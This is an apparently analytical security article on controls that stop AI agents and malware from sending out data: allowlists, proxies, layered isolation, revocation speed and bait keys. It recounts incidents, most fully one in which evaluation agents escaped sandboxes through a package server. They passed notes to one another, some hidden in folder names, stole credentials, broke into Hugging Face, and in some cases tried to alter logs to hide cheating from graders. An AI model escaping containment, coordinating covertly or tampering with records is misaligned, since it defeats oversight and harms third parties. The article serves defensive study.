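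The table assumes a list that a separate system enforces and that includes only the services each environment needs.

| Incident | Where the data went | Would a strict allowlist have refused the transfer? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude's sandbox and Cowork | The attacker's account at Anthropic | No |
| EchoLeak | The attacker's server, through a Teams proxy | No, because the list permitted the proxy |
| Shai-Hulud, September 2025 | An outside address and public GitHub repositories | Only the transfer to the outside address |
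| Shai-Hulud, November 2025 | Public GitHub repositories | No, where the list permits GitHub |
| tj-actions | Public build logs | No, but it could have blocked a download the code relied on |
| LiteLLM, March and October 2026 | Domains that imitated the product's name | Yes |

In the tj-actions attack, the altered action fetched a script from a GitHub site for sharing code snippets, which most builds have no reason to contact. Blocking that site would have stopped this version of the attack, but an attacker could avoid the download by including the script in the action.

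In an internal Anthropic exercise in February 2026, a researcher persuaded an employee to paste a prompt into Claude Code that told it to send cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. Because the instruction came from the user, there was little to trigger a refusal. Anthropic concluded that only controls on the environment would have stopped the theft, such as blocking the address or preventing Claude from reading the credentials file. If the prompt had named an approved service instead, blocking unlisted addresses would not have helped, and only restricting access to the file would have protected it.

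### Repairs that go beyond the domain

Tying each request to the organisation's own account closes the gap in Claude's sandbox. It doesn't stop Shai-Hulud, because the worm published secrets using the victim's own account and token. That case calls for narrower token permissions. A build that updates one private repository doesn't need the right to create repositories or make them public. A company can remove those rights from tokens it issues, but a developer's machine may also hold a token for a personal account, where the company's rules don't apply.

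Read-only access to a service would have stopped the worm from creating repositories, and it suits a job that only installs packages. It can't work for the connection to an AI model, since every prompt is an upload. A read request can still carry data in its web address, as in EchoLeak, and the risk depends on who receives that address. The attacker learns nothing if the service keeps it in a private log, but may be able to recover the data if the service forwards the request or shows account holders detailed statistics about their visitors. An internal package mirror reduces this risk because requests for packages it already holds never reach the outside registry.

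A redirect is a reply that tells a program to try another address. A proxy that checks every new address will refuse a redirect to an unlisted site, but it cannot check a request that the approved service makes from its own servers, as the Teams proxy did. An administrator has to turn that function off at the service or block the requests that trigger it. Anthropic's fix to Cowork blocks the requests. Refusing name lookups for unlisted domains is also sensible, and would have blocked the LiteLLM malware slightly earlier than a rule on connections. It would not have changed the outcome of any other case in the table.

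Build logs need different treatment because the job doesn't choose where they go. After the tj-actions attack, Sharma's company, StepSecurity, added a check that searches logs for leaked secrets. This helps catch mistakes, but the malicious action had encoded the secrets before printing them, so a search for their original form would miss them. It is safer to split the pipeline into one job that runs outsiders' code and has no secrets, and another that holds the secrets and runs only pinned code the company has reviewed. The first job's log can then be public. Splitting the pipeline takes work, particularly for projects whose tests need a live login, and it doesn't protect a company whose tokens have already leaked elsewhere. LiteLLM separated its release environments after March, but this didn't prevent the October attack.

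### An alarm from a GitHub address

In the tj-actions case, monitoring of outgoing traffic raised the first alarm. StepSecurity's Harden-Runner, which records the addresses that each build contacts, flagged the compromised action for contacting an unexpected one. OSV (2025), a public database of software vulnerabilities, identifies the address as GitHub's snippet-sharing site, so a rule that trusted every GitHub domain would have missed it. StepSecurity confirmed the compromise about an hour after the attack began. Most of this account comes from StepSecurity, which sells Harden-Runner, but Unit 42 also credits the company's researchers with the discovery.

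However, the alarm detected the download of the script, not the leak. It would not have gone off if the script had been included in the action. Builds also suit this kind of monitoring because they repeat the same steps and contact the same few addresses each time. An agent that searches the web contacts new sites all day, so a new address is a much weaker warning sign.

A list of destinations would have shown the theft from Cowork as one more connection to Anthropic's API, which the agent contacts constantly. Anthropic warns that after a successful injection, the log shows only an authorised request. The log would have to record which account received each file to reveal the theft.

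Researchers looking for flaws found two of the other cases, EchoLeak and the gap in Claude's sandbox. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* reports that a developer discovered the March malware because a bug in it used up all the machine's memory. Without that bug, the malicious versions might have stayed on PyPI much longer than 46 minutes.

### Evidence that a service is safe to allow

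Before allowing a service, an administrator needs to know every way data sent to it can reach someone outside the company. The provider's documentation can list the service's functions, but a test would be more convincing. Testers would run their own code inside the agent's environment, with a dummy key and a dummy file, and use a second account at the service as the attacker's. They would try to deliver the data to that account, publish it, print it in a log, or make the service forward it to a server they control. A colleague with no access to the company's systems would then check whether any of it had arrived.

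In such a test, trying every function matters more than repeating each attempt. A proxy that accepts an attacker's key will normally accept it every time, so one attempt per function is usually enough, whereas testing an AI model takes many attempts because it may refuse a malicious instruction 99 times and obey it once. The danger is a function that nobody thought to try, as with the file uploads that Anthropic's own sandbox permitted.

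A good test result can also go out of date. A provider can add file storage or public sharing under a domain that customers have already approved, and their allowlists will permit the new function. Providers could reduce this risk by letting customers approve particular operations and accounts instead of a whole domain, so that anything new is blocked by default. Otherwise, the customer has to repeat the test whenever the service changes.

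Some uses of GitHub could plausibly be kept from carrying stolen data. An agent that gets its packages from an internal mirror and can write to only one private repository has few ways to send data to an outsider. These restrictions can't work for an agent whose job is to publish code in a public repository. Anyone can read what it writes there, so the company has to keep secrets away from that agent.

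## What happens when the attacker breaks the control itself?

An internal package mirror keeps an agent off the internet only while the mirror is secure. In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into such a mirror, used it to get online, and then broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI calls this the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking without authorisation.

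The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and agents that got stuck went looking for the answers online. An unreleased research model did most of the damage, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. OpenAI had left off its product safeguards to measure what the models could do without them. Redwood Research, which investigated without payment from OpenAI, counted roughly 1,200 agents that should have been isolated. Nobody told the agents to attack another company, so this was a control incident as NIST, NSA and CISA use the term.

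Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced the break-in on 16 July, before the company knew whose agents were responsible. The company's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), published on 27 July, reconstructs the break-in in detail.

### A package server with its own internet connection

OpenAI's research sandboxes had no direct internet access for these tests. The agents still needed software packages, so OpenAI let them use an internal copy of Artifactory, JFrog's package server, which fetched packages from public registries for them. Many sandboxes logged in to it with the same credential.

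This design depended on the server fetching only packages. But the server had its own internet connection, and agents found a flaw that let them send other requests through the server. The design also depended on sandboxes using the server only to install software. The shared credential let them write files there too, so agents left the first notes for each other without exploiting a flaw. Sandboxes that OpenAI had isolated from one another could then exchange methods and stolen credentials.

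| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Reached an outside site through the package server for the first time | An internal team noticed disallowed internet access at about this time |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator rights on the server and scanned the internal network | A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but on-call staff advised that stopping the evaluation wasn't required |
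| 4–5 July | Overloaded the server until it failed | Found the compromise, shut the server down on 5 July and rebuilt it |
| 8 July | Reached the internet again through the rebuilt server | Had resumed cybersecurity evaluations the day before |
| 19 July | Gained administrator access to a research cluster, a group of servers managed together | Received an alert about unusual use of the server's cloud identities and began stopping the evaluation |

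The July repairs removed the shared credential, blocked the vulnerable functions and limited the requests that sandboxes could make. The server was still reachable from the sandboxes and connected to the internet. Agents got out again less than 47 hours after the rebuilt server came online. They also rebuilt the message board, this time with messages stored in folder names.

On 9 July an agent gained root on the virtual machine that contained its sandbox and tried to connect to the internet directly. OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked the connection, so the agent went through the package server instead. The controls failed to stop this because they trusted that server, which the agents could use as a relay.

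The agents seem at first to have had read-only access. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, an independent study of material the agents left in public, found that they could load web addresses but not submit data. They got round this by combining public web services, and created almost a million shortened links. These links carried whole programs, a fragment at a time.

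### Hugging Face's dataset workers

Hugging Face runs servers, called workers, that process uploaded datasets for display. The software had a list that limited the outside addresses from which a dataset could load files. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) explains that the list did not cover files on the worker's own disk. On 11 July the agents used this gap to read a worker's environment, which contained production credentials. A second flaw let them run commands, which they eventually did on 41 workers.

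The agents directed the attack from a sandbox they had taken over at another cloud company. That machine had no direct network path to Hugging Face's cluster, according to the company's summary, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). The agents instead wrote their commands to a public dataset on Hugging Face's own platform. A program on each captured worker checked the dataset every five seconds, ran any new commands and uploaded the results to the same place. Blocking connections between the workers and the outside sandbox would not have closed this channel, because both sides only had to reach Hugging Face.

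The agents sent out stolen files in a similar way. For example, one downloaded a private 16-megabyte archive belonging to CyberGym, a related benchmark, encrypted it, split it into five parts and uploaded them to a public dataset. The agents also took four private code repositories and credentials for databases, cloud accounts and the company's messaging system. According to Hugging Face, the only customer content they reached was five datasets that appear to be connected to the two benchmarks, and they didn't affect any other public models or datasets.

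### One VPN key and 181 new machines

Hugging Face also restricted access to its code repositories at the network level. Its virtual private network (VPN) lets approved machines elsewhere join its internal network. This protection depended on only approved machines having valid VPN identities.

Tailscale (2026), the VPN's supplier, reports that the agents read a store of 136 keys. One was a reusable key for adding automated test machines to the network. The agents copied it to outside sandboxes and enrolled 181 machines over several days. They then used the VPN to bypass the limits on the repositories and download the code. Tailscale found no flaw in its software, which had accepted a valid key as designed. It recommends replacing reusable keys with a check of each machine's identity by the cloud provider, so that there is no long-lived key to copy.

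A shared account also weakened the separation between Hugging Face's clusters. According to noze, a configuration error gave the account full administrator rights in several of them. The agents gained administrator or host-level access across multiple clusters less than 13 hours after running their first command on a single worker.

Several monitoring tools detected parts of the attack. According to noze, the alerts weren't given high enough priority, and nobody connected them while the attack was under way. Hugging Face said in its first disclosure that its AI-assisted monitoring exposed the compromise by combining those signals. Both accounts can be true if the signals were combined only towards the end. The attack had lasted four and a half days when the security team cut off the agents' access on 13 July.

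### What each approach would have stopped

Neither company has published a replay of the attack against other transfer controls, so the answers below are analysis, not findings.

Content inspection would probably have caught some of the credentials and missed the archive. When Hugging Face searched its logs for plaintext secrets, it found only 25% of what it later recovered by reversing the agents' encoding. A live scanner with the same detection rate could still have been useful, because a single production key in outgoing traffic is reason enough to shut down a worker, but it would have been much less useful for blocking the rest. Swarm traces found hundreds of encoding formats in the agents' public links, and the five encrypted pieces of the archive had no readable content to match. Encrypted and compressed files are also common on a site that hosts datasets.

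The most valuable control missing at OpenAI was probably a separate limit on where the package server could connect. A firewall that let the server reach only a few package registries would have blocked connections to Hugging Face and to the public bug tracker that agents reached first on 8 July. It would have kept blocking them after the agents took over the server, provided they couldn't change the firewall. The agents might still have been able to reach the outside storage service for software where they kept stolen credentials and attack files in somebody else's account, because a package server may have good reason to contact such a service.

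At Hugging Face, an allowlist of destinations couldn't have excluded the company's own platform. But if the workers don't need to publish datasets, the platform could refuse dataset uploads from them, whatever user credential the uploads carry. That narrower rule might have worked, because the agents would then have had to send the results elsewhere, where an ordinary allowlist could block them.

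A volume limit would not have protected the archive. Its 16 megabytes are 0.16% of the 10-gigabyte daily cap used as an example earlier, and even a 731-megabyte private file that the agents also took would have used only about 7%. Neither company reports any theft of OpenAI's model weights, but the dates show how a cap might have limited one. Between the renewed access on 8 July and the start of the shutdown on 19 July, a 10-gigabyte daily cap would have let out at most 117 gigabytes, about half of the 225-gigabyte compressed model in the earlier example. From 26 May to the first shutdown on 5 July, it would have let out up to 400 gigabytes, enough for the whole model if the route had stayed open throughout. Copying the whole model under the cap would have taken about three weeks, and OpenAI would have had to act within that time on what its staff saw in May.

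Better credentials would have removed several steps of the attack. On 10 July an agent found 14 working Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset, all with write permission. Short-lived tokens would probably have expired before the agent found them. Tailscale argues that a proxy that adds credentials to requests, like the brokers described earlier, would have kept the agents from obtaining the 136 keys. Tailscale sells such a proxy, but its reasoning is sound when it comes to preventing agents from copying keys. Agents in control of a worker could still have sent requests through the broker.

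Short lifetimes also stop helping once an attacker has the key that signs the tokens. At both companies the agents stole signing keys and used them to make valid tokens. An attacker who can do this can replace a 15-minute token whenever it expires. On 19 July agents running a different OpenAI model found one of the stolen keys in the package server's cache, where earlier agents had left it, and used it to regain administrator access. Hardware that signs without revealing the key would have prevented this reuse, although the agents could still have requested signatures while they controlled the server.

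If the archive's owners had encrypted it before uploading it and kept the key somewhere else, the agents would have copied a file they couldn't read. But Hugging Face's workers couldn't have processed it for display either.

### OpenAI's changes to its network

OpenAI first responded on 20 July by blocking ExploitGym, denying all outbound access from the research sandboxes and cutting them off from Artifactory, which it later removed from that environment. Its longer-term design assumes that an attacker may take over any single machine or service.

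OpenAI now requires high-risk code to run in a virtual machine behind two separate layers of network isolation, one belonging to the sandbox and the other to the surrounding cluster. An agent that escapes the sandbox should still meet a network barrier it doesn't control. OpenAI is also restricting outbound traffic to approved destinations, including traffic routed indirectly through a shared service. The riskiest workloads get no direct or indirect internet access and can get web content only from a service that supplies cached copies.

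Another change is meant to prevent workloads and compromised services from altering their own boundary, because a firewall offers little protection if a program behind it can create a new connection to the outside. On 19 July, for example, agents used stolen credentials to create public load balancers, which direct traffic from the internet to internal servers, and may have exposed part of the research infrastructure.

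OpenAI is adding detection of intrusions, exfiltration and unusual volumes on connections that remain open. Its design mainly restricts where data can go, and this adds some monitoring of what leaves and how much. OpenAI also says its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted security staff more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. That is encouraging, but OpenAI made this judgement with full knowledge of the attack, and the system might do worse against an attack that looked different.

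The cached web service is a particular concern because it is another shared proxy. In May, agents permitted to use OpenAI's existing web cache created repositories on Hugging Face through it and set up their own relay there. A service that only returns stored pages can't forward an agent's data while it works as intended, but if agents took it over, the outer network layer would have to stop them. OpenAI has described these layers but hasn't published results from testing them against a compromised cache.

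Hugging Face fixed the flaws in its dataset processing, rebuilt the affected servers, replaced credentials and tightened the rules on what can start in its clusters. According to noze, it also blocked workers from the internal cloud service that issues machine credentials.

### Endpoint software on a captured machine

An attacker with root on a machine also controls its endpoint DLP software, and can switch it off or feed it false information without finding a flaw in it.

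OpenAI came close to a wider version of this problem on 19 July. Its monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC, and by 14:43 agents were using stolen credentials to read 956 secrets, including credentials for the tool's own sensors. OpenAI does not report that the agents tampered with the sensors. But depending on what those credentials allowed, an attacker might have been able to send false readings or disable sensors on machines that were still secure. Credentials for a security tool therefore shouldn't be in a store that the tool is supposed to protect.

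At Hugging Face, the agents ran the VPN software with its reporting to Tailscale turned off. Removing the option to turn it off wouldn't have helped much, because an attacker can edit the software. But customers can also turn on logs that record each connection from both ends. A captured machine may send no logs, but the machines it contacts will still report the connection, and the mismatch is a warning sign.

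DLP can use the same method. If the endpoint software stops reporting, a separate network device can cut the machine off until somebody checks it. Root access to the machine doesn't give the attacker control of that device. A careful attacker may keep the software running and make its reports look normal, so the network also needs its own count of what the machine sends.

Keeping logs elsewhere seems to have worked in at least one respect. OpenAI found that its models sometimes tried to alter their outputs or message logs to hide cheating from the automated grader. None of the attempts it observed changed the logs its graders and monitors used.

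### Proxies as targets

Moving a control from the endpoint to a proxy protects it from an attacker with root on the endpoint. But the proxy is also software that has to process whatever hostile code sends, and it has more network access than that code. OpenAI describes four previously unknown flaws that agents found in its package server and used between 26 June and 13 July. Fixing one route at a time didn't keep up with the agents.

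Artifactory also had a lot of code to attack, because it stores packages in many formats, manages accounts and runs plug-ins. A proxy that only compares hostnames with a list has far less, but it can't see what a permitted connection contains. A TLS-inspecting proxy decrypts the contents, so an attacker who takes it over can read every secret that passes through it. A credential broker can check each request in detail, but it holds the real keys. Designers have to weigh what a proxy can check against what an attacker would gain by taking it over. One sensible compromise is to put a simple firewall outside the complicated proxy and give the proxy no rights over the firewall.

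Other attackers may soon be able to do the same. OpenAI expects hostile groups to use teams of agents deliberately, and considers such attacks a credible near-term threat to companies. It expects these attacks to be more sophisticated than the July attack, with agents finding weaknesses faster and trying several routes at once.

This is a forecast, but the July attack alone makes it unwise to rely on one hardened proxy, because the agents kept finding new flaws in the same server after OpenAI repaired it.

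SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argues that the July attack was new in its speed and autonomy, not in its methods, and recommends familiar measures such as narrow permissions and short-lived credentials. This advice suits the Hugging Face side of the attack, where much of the damage was possible because of reusable keys and an account with excessive permissions. It applies less well to the package server, where defenders couldn't patch a flaw they didn't know about. Speed also matters more than the advice suggests. On 11 July the agents took 7,677 recorded actions, an average of one every 11 seconds, so they could try many ideas that a human attacker would have skipped.

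### Layers that share a weakness

Defenders reply that an attacker who breaks one control still has to break the others. OpenAI makes this argument in its report, which recommends several independent controls for each security goal. Suppose each of two layers has a 10% chance of failing during an attack. If the failures are independent, both fail with probability

0.1 × 0.1 = 1%.

Now suppose there is also a 5% chance that the attacker obtains one administrator credential that disables both layers. The probability that both fail becomes

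0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1² ≈ 6%.

Adding a third layer that also has a 10% failure rate, and that the same credential can disable, reduces the overall failure rate only to about 5.1%. Removing the shared credential from the original two layers brings it back to 1%. These percentages are invented to illustrate how a company can buy more security products and remain almost as exposed.

The July attack had several such shared weaknesses. OpenAI's network controls trusted the package server, and the sandboxes all logged in to it with one credential. At Hugging Face, a single account gave access to several clusters, and one store held 136 keys. Controls that looked separate either failed together or became irrelevant when another failed.

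The agents often broke the layers one at a time and kept what they had gained, so an attacker doesn't have to defeat them all at once. They shared working methods on the message board, and the stolen signing key was still useful six days later. A second, independent layer mostly adds delay unless defenders notice the first failure, replace the affected keys and rebuild the affected machine before the attacker gets through it.

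The argument for layering controls is still sound. On 9 July OpenAI's outbound controls stopped an agent that had broken out of its sandbox. If the same controls had restricted the package server, the agent would have needed another flaw in a different system. But the incident undermines the assumption that two controls are independent because they have different names or run on different machines.

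### Tests that would show independence

A company can begin by listing what each layer depends on, including administrator accounts, signing keys, secret stores, software suppliers and the system that installs updates. Anything listed under two layers could cause both to fail. For example, two firewalls from one supplier may have the same flaw, and two different firewalls may both accept a bad rule from the same configuration system.

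The more convincing test is to break one layer on purpose. Testers would get root on the package server, with every other control unchanged, and try to send a random dummy file and a dummy key to a machine outside the company. They would then repeat this with control of the sandbox host, the inner firewall, the identity service and the monitoring system in turn. Each time, they should record whether any of the data arrived and whether a system outside their control detected the attempt.

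A test like this would probably have exposed the main weakness in OpenAI's old design, which was that anyone who controlled the package server could reach outside sites. The testers would have started with control of the server, so they wouldn't have needed to discover the flaws that the agents later used.

The testers should also try to alter the controls. They could use the credentials on a captured machine to try to add a firewall rule, create a public load balancer, disable a sensor or delete a log. A control that blocks the dummy file but lets the testers rewrite its rules fails the test. The company should also switch off each layer in turn and check whether traffic stops or another layer still blocks it, and whether anyone receives an alert.

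Passing one test is weak evidence that a control will stop an attacker whose methods vary from run to run. If 30 separate attempts by AI testers all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 10% per attempt, at 95% confidence. A company that expects thousands of attempts needs many more trials, or a simpler boundary whose rules it can check directly.

Tests also have to be repeated because networks change. OpenAI says security gaps often arise from several small changes that seem unrelated, and it plans to use its own models to test its boundaries regularly. Those tests would be more persuasive to outsiders if OpenAI published which layer each test assumed was compromised, how many attempts the testers made, and how much dummy data got out.

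## Can defenders react before a stolen credential is used?

A control that only delays an attacker is useful if defenders act during the delay. After a key leaks, they have until the thief first uses it. A company that notices the leak and cancels the key before then loses nothing, so some defenders would let doubtful messages through and spend their money on detection and fast revocation. Others argue that thieves now test stolen keys with software, often before anyone has read the alert, so defenders have to block the transfer. This dispute is only about credentials, because revocation can't help once model weights have been stolen.

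### Two million prompts carrying bait

*Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reports that the security company Dragos put bait secrets into nearly two million prompts and found that three AI providers had been breached. KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* describes the design. Dragos sent the prompts to widely used AI services between July and November 2026. The bait included web links and real Amazon cloud keys, which opened only empty accounts that logged every request. Each secret appeared in exactly one prompt, so if someone used a key, Dragos could tell which prompt they had read and which model, route and privacy setting that prompt had used.

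The route matters because many customers reach models through a router, a service that passes requests on to other companies. To trace these companies, Dragos put a link to an image on its own server in each request, so any system that fetched the image revealed its network address. Dragos also sent slightly broken requests, and each router included the next system's error message in its own, which exposed the chain. Dragos traced about 2,000 routes this way, and several hundred included a system it couldn't identify.

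The largest theft came in late October. Dragos had sent a couple of hundred keys to one provider during a few short periods, and the attacker got every request from those periods. Some of the stolen keys were in requests that the provider had rejected before any model ran. Dragos infers that the attacker was copying requests as they arrived, but nobody has confirmed this. In the other two breaches, some of the stolen prompts carried a Zero Data Retention flag, which means the provider shouldn't routinely store them. None of the three providers knew of its breach until Dragos told them.

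In *Dragos Canary Study* (McDaniel, 2026), the stolen keys drew tens of thousands of requests. In some cases the attackers tested keys within hours. They also searched for more secrets and tried to create their own accounts, which could have kept working after Amazon cancelled the stolen key.

A used key is strong evidence that someone read a particular prompt, but it doesn't identify the thief or show how they got in. Secrets sent to two of the providers turned up together on one rented server, which suggests that one attacker had compromised both. An unused key shows very little, because a thief may have copied it and never tried it, so the count of three providers is a minimum. Outsiders can't check the result with the providers, because Dragos hasn't named them. OpenRouter, which runs a large router, announced in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) that it had removed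 three providers and withdrawn Zero Data Retention status from 125 endpoints, some of them as a precaution. Neither company has said whether these are the same three providers.

An opened link is weaker evidence of theft than a used key. MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, said its security monitoring had collected links from some requests and automatically opened some of them, according to *OpenRouter 背後推論供應商的資料處理事件* (2026), a news summary in Chinese. This may breach a customer's privacy settings without any theft. Other details can make an opened link more informative. Somebody posted a bait link in a workplace chat 24 days after Dragos had sent the prompt, and six devices opened it within two minutes. Dragos had given the provider only the first eight characters of the link, so whoever posted it had access to a stored copy.

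### How quickly thieves use a key

Dragos knows when it sent each key and when someone first tried it, but usually not when the thief copied it. If a thief first tries a key five hours after Dragos sent it, the thief may have copied it only a minute earlier.

Honeypots, which are decoy computers set up to attract attackers, can record the moment of theft. *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys With A Fake GrokBot* (hrbrmstr, 2026) describes a small group of honeypots that offered files containing bait Amazon credentials. On 29 August a machine in Tokyo took 17 sets and, within ten seconds, tried to use them to run an AI model. On 3 September a machine in Brussels did the same, again after ten seconds. A thief can therefore act faster than a person can read an alert, although these are only two timings, probably of the same script, and a thief who has to find a key in a stolen prompt may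 need longer.

Other evidence points to automation. McCloskey (2026), in *Beyond valid credentials*, found attackers' programs that test each key in a list of Amazon keys for access to AI models and save the ones that work. McDaniel reports that Microsoft observed an AI agent go from scanning GitHub to taking data from a cloud service that stores secrets in about five minutes.

In the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a production worker first exposed its environment at 04:38 UTC on Saturday 11 July, according to OpenAI. By 05:04, 26 minutes later, live production credentials were on the agents' shared message board. OpenAI doesn't say when the credentials were first used, so this interval measures how fast the agents shared them.

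The agents were slower to use some other keys. They extracted the VPN key at 20:18 that evening, but OpenAI's timeline first records them enrolling a machine with it at 22:59 the next day. Two days before the break-in, they had found another company's credentials in a public archive of pasted text, and their first confirmed upload with those credentials came 45 minutes later.

| Case | Clock starts | Clock stops | Interval |
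|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots | Thief takes a bait key | Thief tries it | 10 seconds |
| Microsoft's case, as McDaniel reports it | Agent scans GitHub | Agent takes data from a store of secrets | About 5 minutes |
| Hugging Face worker | Worker discloses its environment | Credentials appear on the message board | 26 minutes |
| Credentials in a public archive | Agents find them | First confirmed upload | 45 minutes |
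| Dragos | Dragos sends the prompt | Thief tests the key | Hours, in some cases |
| Hugging Face VPN key | Agents extract it | First recorded enrolment | 26 hours 41 minutes |

A thief who acts within ten seconds can use a stolen token before it expires, even if it lasts only 15 minutes. But a team that noticed the leak at once and could cancel keys within 20 minutes would have had time to act in four of these six cases.

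Companies often take much longer. hrbrmstr points out that a key leaked at nine in the morning will work for most of the day if the company replaces its keys every night. Many exposed keys last longer. On 26 May OpenAI's agents used Hugging Face tokens that were already public to create a repository, and on 10 July they found the 14 working tokens described earlier. LiteLLM's exposed master key still worked after about five months. These cases don't show what share of exposed keys keep working, because they leave out the keys that owners had already cancelled.

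Both companies in the July intrusion have since promised faster alerts. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI staff will receive an alert within 30 minutes if problems arise. An alert at the 30-minute limit would come four minutes too late to stop credentials from spreading as they did on 11 July. Hugging Face now aims to page a responder within minutes of a serious warning at any time of the week, according to SecurityBrief UK. A page after five minutes would have left 21 minutes to find and cancel the credentials, if a monitor had recognised the first disclosure as serious.

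### Ten real leaks and 10,000 false alarms

Blocking avoids this race, but it requires a decision about every message. Suppose a company's staff and agents send one million messages a day, of which ten contain a real leak. A scanner detects 99% of leaks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages. Each day it produces

10 × 0.99 ≈ 10 true alarms and 999,990 × 0.01 ≈ 10,000 false ones.

Only about one in a thousand of the scanner's alarms is real, because harmless messages outnumber leaks by 100,000 to one and the scanner wrongly flags a small fraction of them.

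If the company blocks every flagged message, it stops 10,000 legitimate ones a day. Agents suffer more than people because one task can involve many messages. If the errors are independent, an agent that sends 50 harmless messages has a

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39%

chance of losing at least one. A company in this position has a strong reason to let the messages through and send alerts instead.

People then have to review the alerts, and at five minutes each, 10,000 alerts take about 830 hours. A team of five working eight-hour days could check 480 a day and, if it chose at random, would find one real leak every two days on average. The other leaks would remain in the queue while thieves tested the keys.

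The figures change a lot if the rule covers only exact copies of the company's own live keys. A random 40-character string will almost never match one. The remaining false alarms come mainly from keys being sent to the services they unlock, so the rule has to exempt those services. Suppose the rule then wrongly flags one message in a million but catches only half of the leaks, because the other half involve disguised or unregistered keys.

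| Rule | Real leaks caught per day | False alarms per day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad scanner, 1% false-positive rate | 9.9 | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| Broad scanner, 0.01% false-positive rate | 9.9 | 100 | 9% |
| Exact live keys only | 5 | 1 | 83% |

These rates are invented, and a real company would have to measure its own. With numbers like those in the last row, it could block every match and have someone review the one mistake a day. It would still miss five leaks, probably including most deliberate thefts.

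### Cancelling keys automatically

Automatic revocation works without waiting for a person to act. When a scanner finds a possible key, software checks with the issuing service whether the key is live. If it is, the service cancels it and gives a replacement to the programs that need one.

A broad scanner is more useful when the service that issued the keys checks each flagged string, because most strings that look like keys aren't. If the service finds no matching key, it does nothing, so a false alarm about an order number leads to a quick lookup instead of a blocked message. Mistakes about live keys are more serious, because cancelling a production key before every program has its replacement can cause an outage. An attacker could deliberately trigger the scanner to cause one. A company might therefore cancel a developer's test key immediately but require a person's approval before cancelling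 the key to its main database.

How quickly the service refuses a leaked key determines which thieves it stops. If it refuses the key five seconds after the leak, even the honeypot thief is too late. If it takes a minute, that thief has already used the key, but the slower attackers in the table would still fail. A company that cancels a key after it has been used also has to check what the thief did with it, because a new account created with the key may still work.

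Revoking a key sometimes makes sense even without proof of theft, because replacing it is often less work than investigating whether anyone read it. Atlas Cloud, which resells MiniMax's models, advised customers to treat any secrets they had sent to three of those models as leaked and to revoke them.

Defenders can revoke a stolen credential only after something detects the leak. If an attacker encrypts the credential and the scanner misses it, defenders have no reason to revoke it.

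### Bait that raises an alarm when a thief uses it

A bait credential, also called a canary, can reveal a theft that the scanner missed. The cloud service raises the alarm when someone tries the key, no matter how the thief disguised it on the way out. hrbrmstr's bait keys belonged to an account with a rule that denied every action, so the thieves gained nothing and left a record of what they had tried.

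False alarms should be rare because no legitimate program needs the decoy key. A coding agent could still cause one if it finds the key in a configuration file and tries it when its own login fails, but the company would probably want to know about that too.

Bait also works only if the thief tries it. If a machine holds one real key and nine bait keys, and a thief tries one at random, the chance of an alarm is 90%. A script that tests all ten will set off an alarm, but it may use the real key in the same second. One operator in hrbrmstr's study made 34 requests within a second. Bait therefore can't guarantee a warning before the real key is first used, but it can shorten the time the thief has to keep using it. A company can set the alarm to cancel every real key stored beside the bait, without waiting to learn which ones the thief copied.

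Some defenders also try to slow the attacker down. Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay* (2026) describes traps that draw AI attackers into wasted work after the bait raises an alarm. Tracebit, which supplied hrbrmstr's bait, tested nine kinds of trap against seven models in 773 runs. Even a few extra minutes could help a team that needs 20 minutes to cancel its keys.

Defenders who favor fast response can still use blocking, but only for exact copies of live keys going to unapproved destinations, where mistakes are rare. They can use automatic revocation and bait for other cases.

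### Measuring the race

Two durations and one percentage would settle most of this dispute for a particular company. Let B be the share of leaks that it blocks, U the time from a leak to the thief's first use of the key, and R the time from the leak until the service refuses the key. The share of leaks that end in use is

(1 − B) × P(U < R),

where P(U < R) is the chance that the thief wins the race after an unblocked leak. If the company blocks half of its leaks and the thief wins 20% of the remaining races, 10% of leaks end in use. The company has to measure that 20% on the leaks its blocking rule misses. Many of them will involve disguised keys, which may not trigger revocation either.

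Researchers could measure time to use by planting bait keys in prompts, logs, public code and package builds, and recording when each key is stolen and first tried, wherever possible. They should publish the fastest times as well as the median, because a single average would hide the difference between a script that tries a key within ten seconds and a person who tries it the next day. They should also report how many keys were never tried.

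Measuring how long defenders take to revoke a stolen key requires unannounced drills with harmless live keys, including some early on a Saturday. The timing should end when the service refuses the key, since a key may keep working for a while after someone cancels it.

To measure the share of leaks a scanner blocks, independent testers would mix plain and disguised leaks into ordinary traffic and report that share with the false-positive rate. A scanner that blocks 99% of leaks and 1% of legitimate messages may be less useful than one that blocks half the leaks and almost no legitimate messages. With 100 test leaks, the measured share would have a margin of error of up to about ten percentage points.

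A company can safely rely on alerts for most messages if its slowest revocations are faster than the fastest thieves. Taking 20 minutes to revoke a key is too slow, because the honeypot thief would have had it for 19 minutes and 50 seconds by then.
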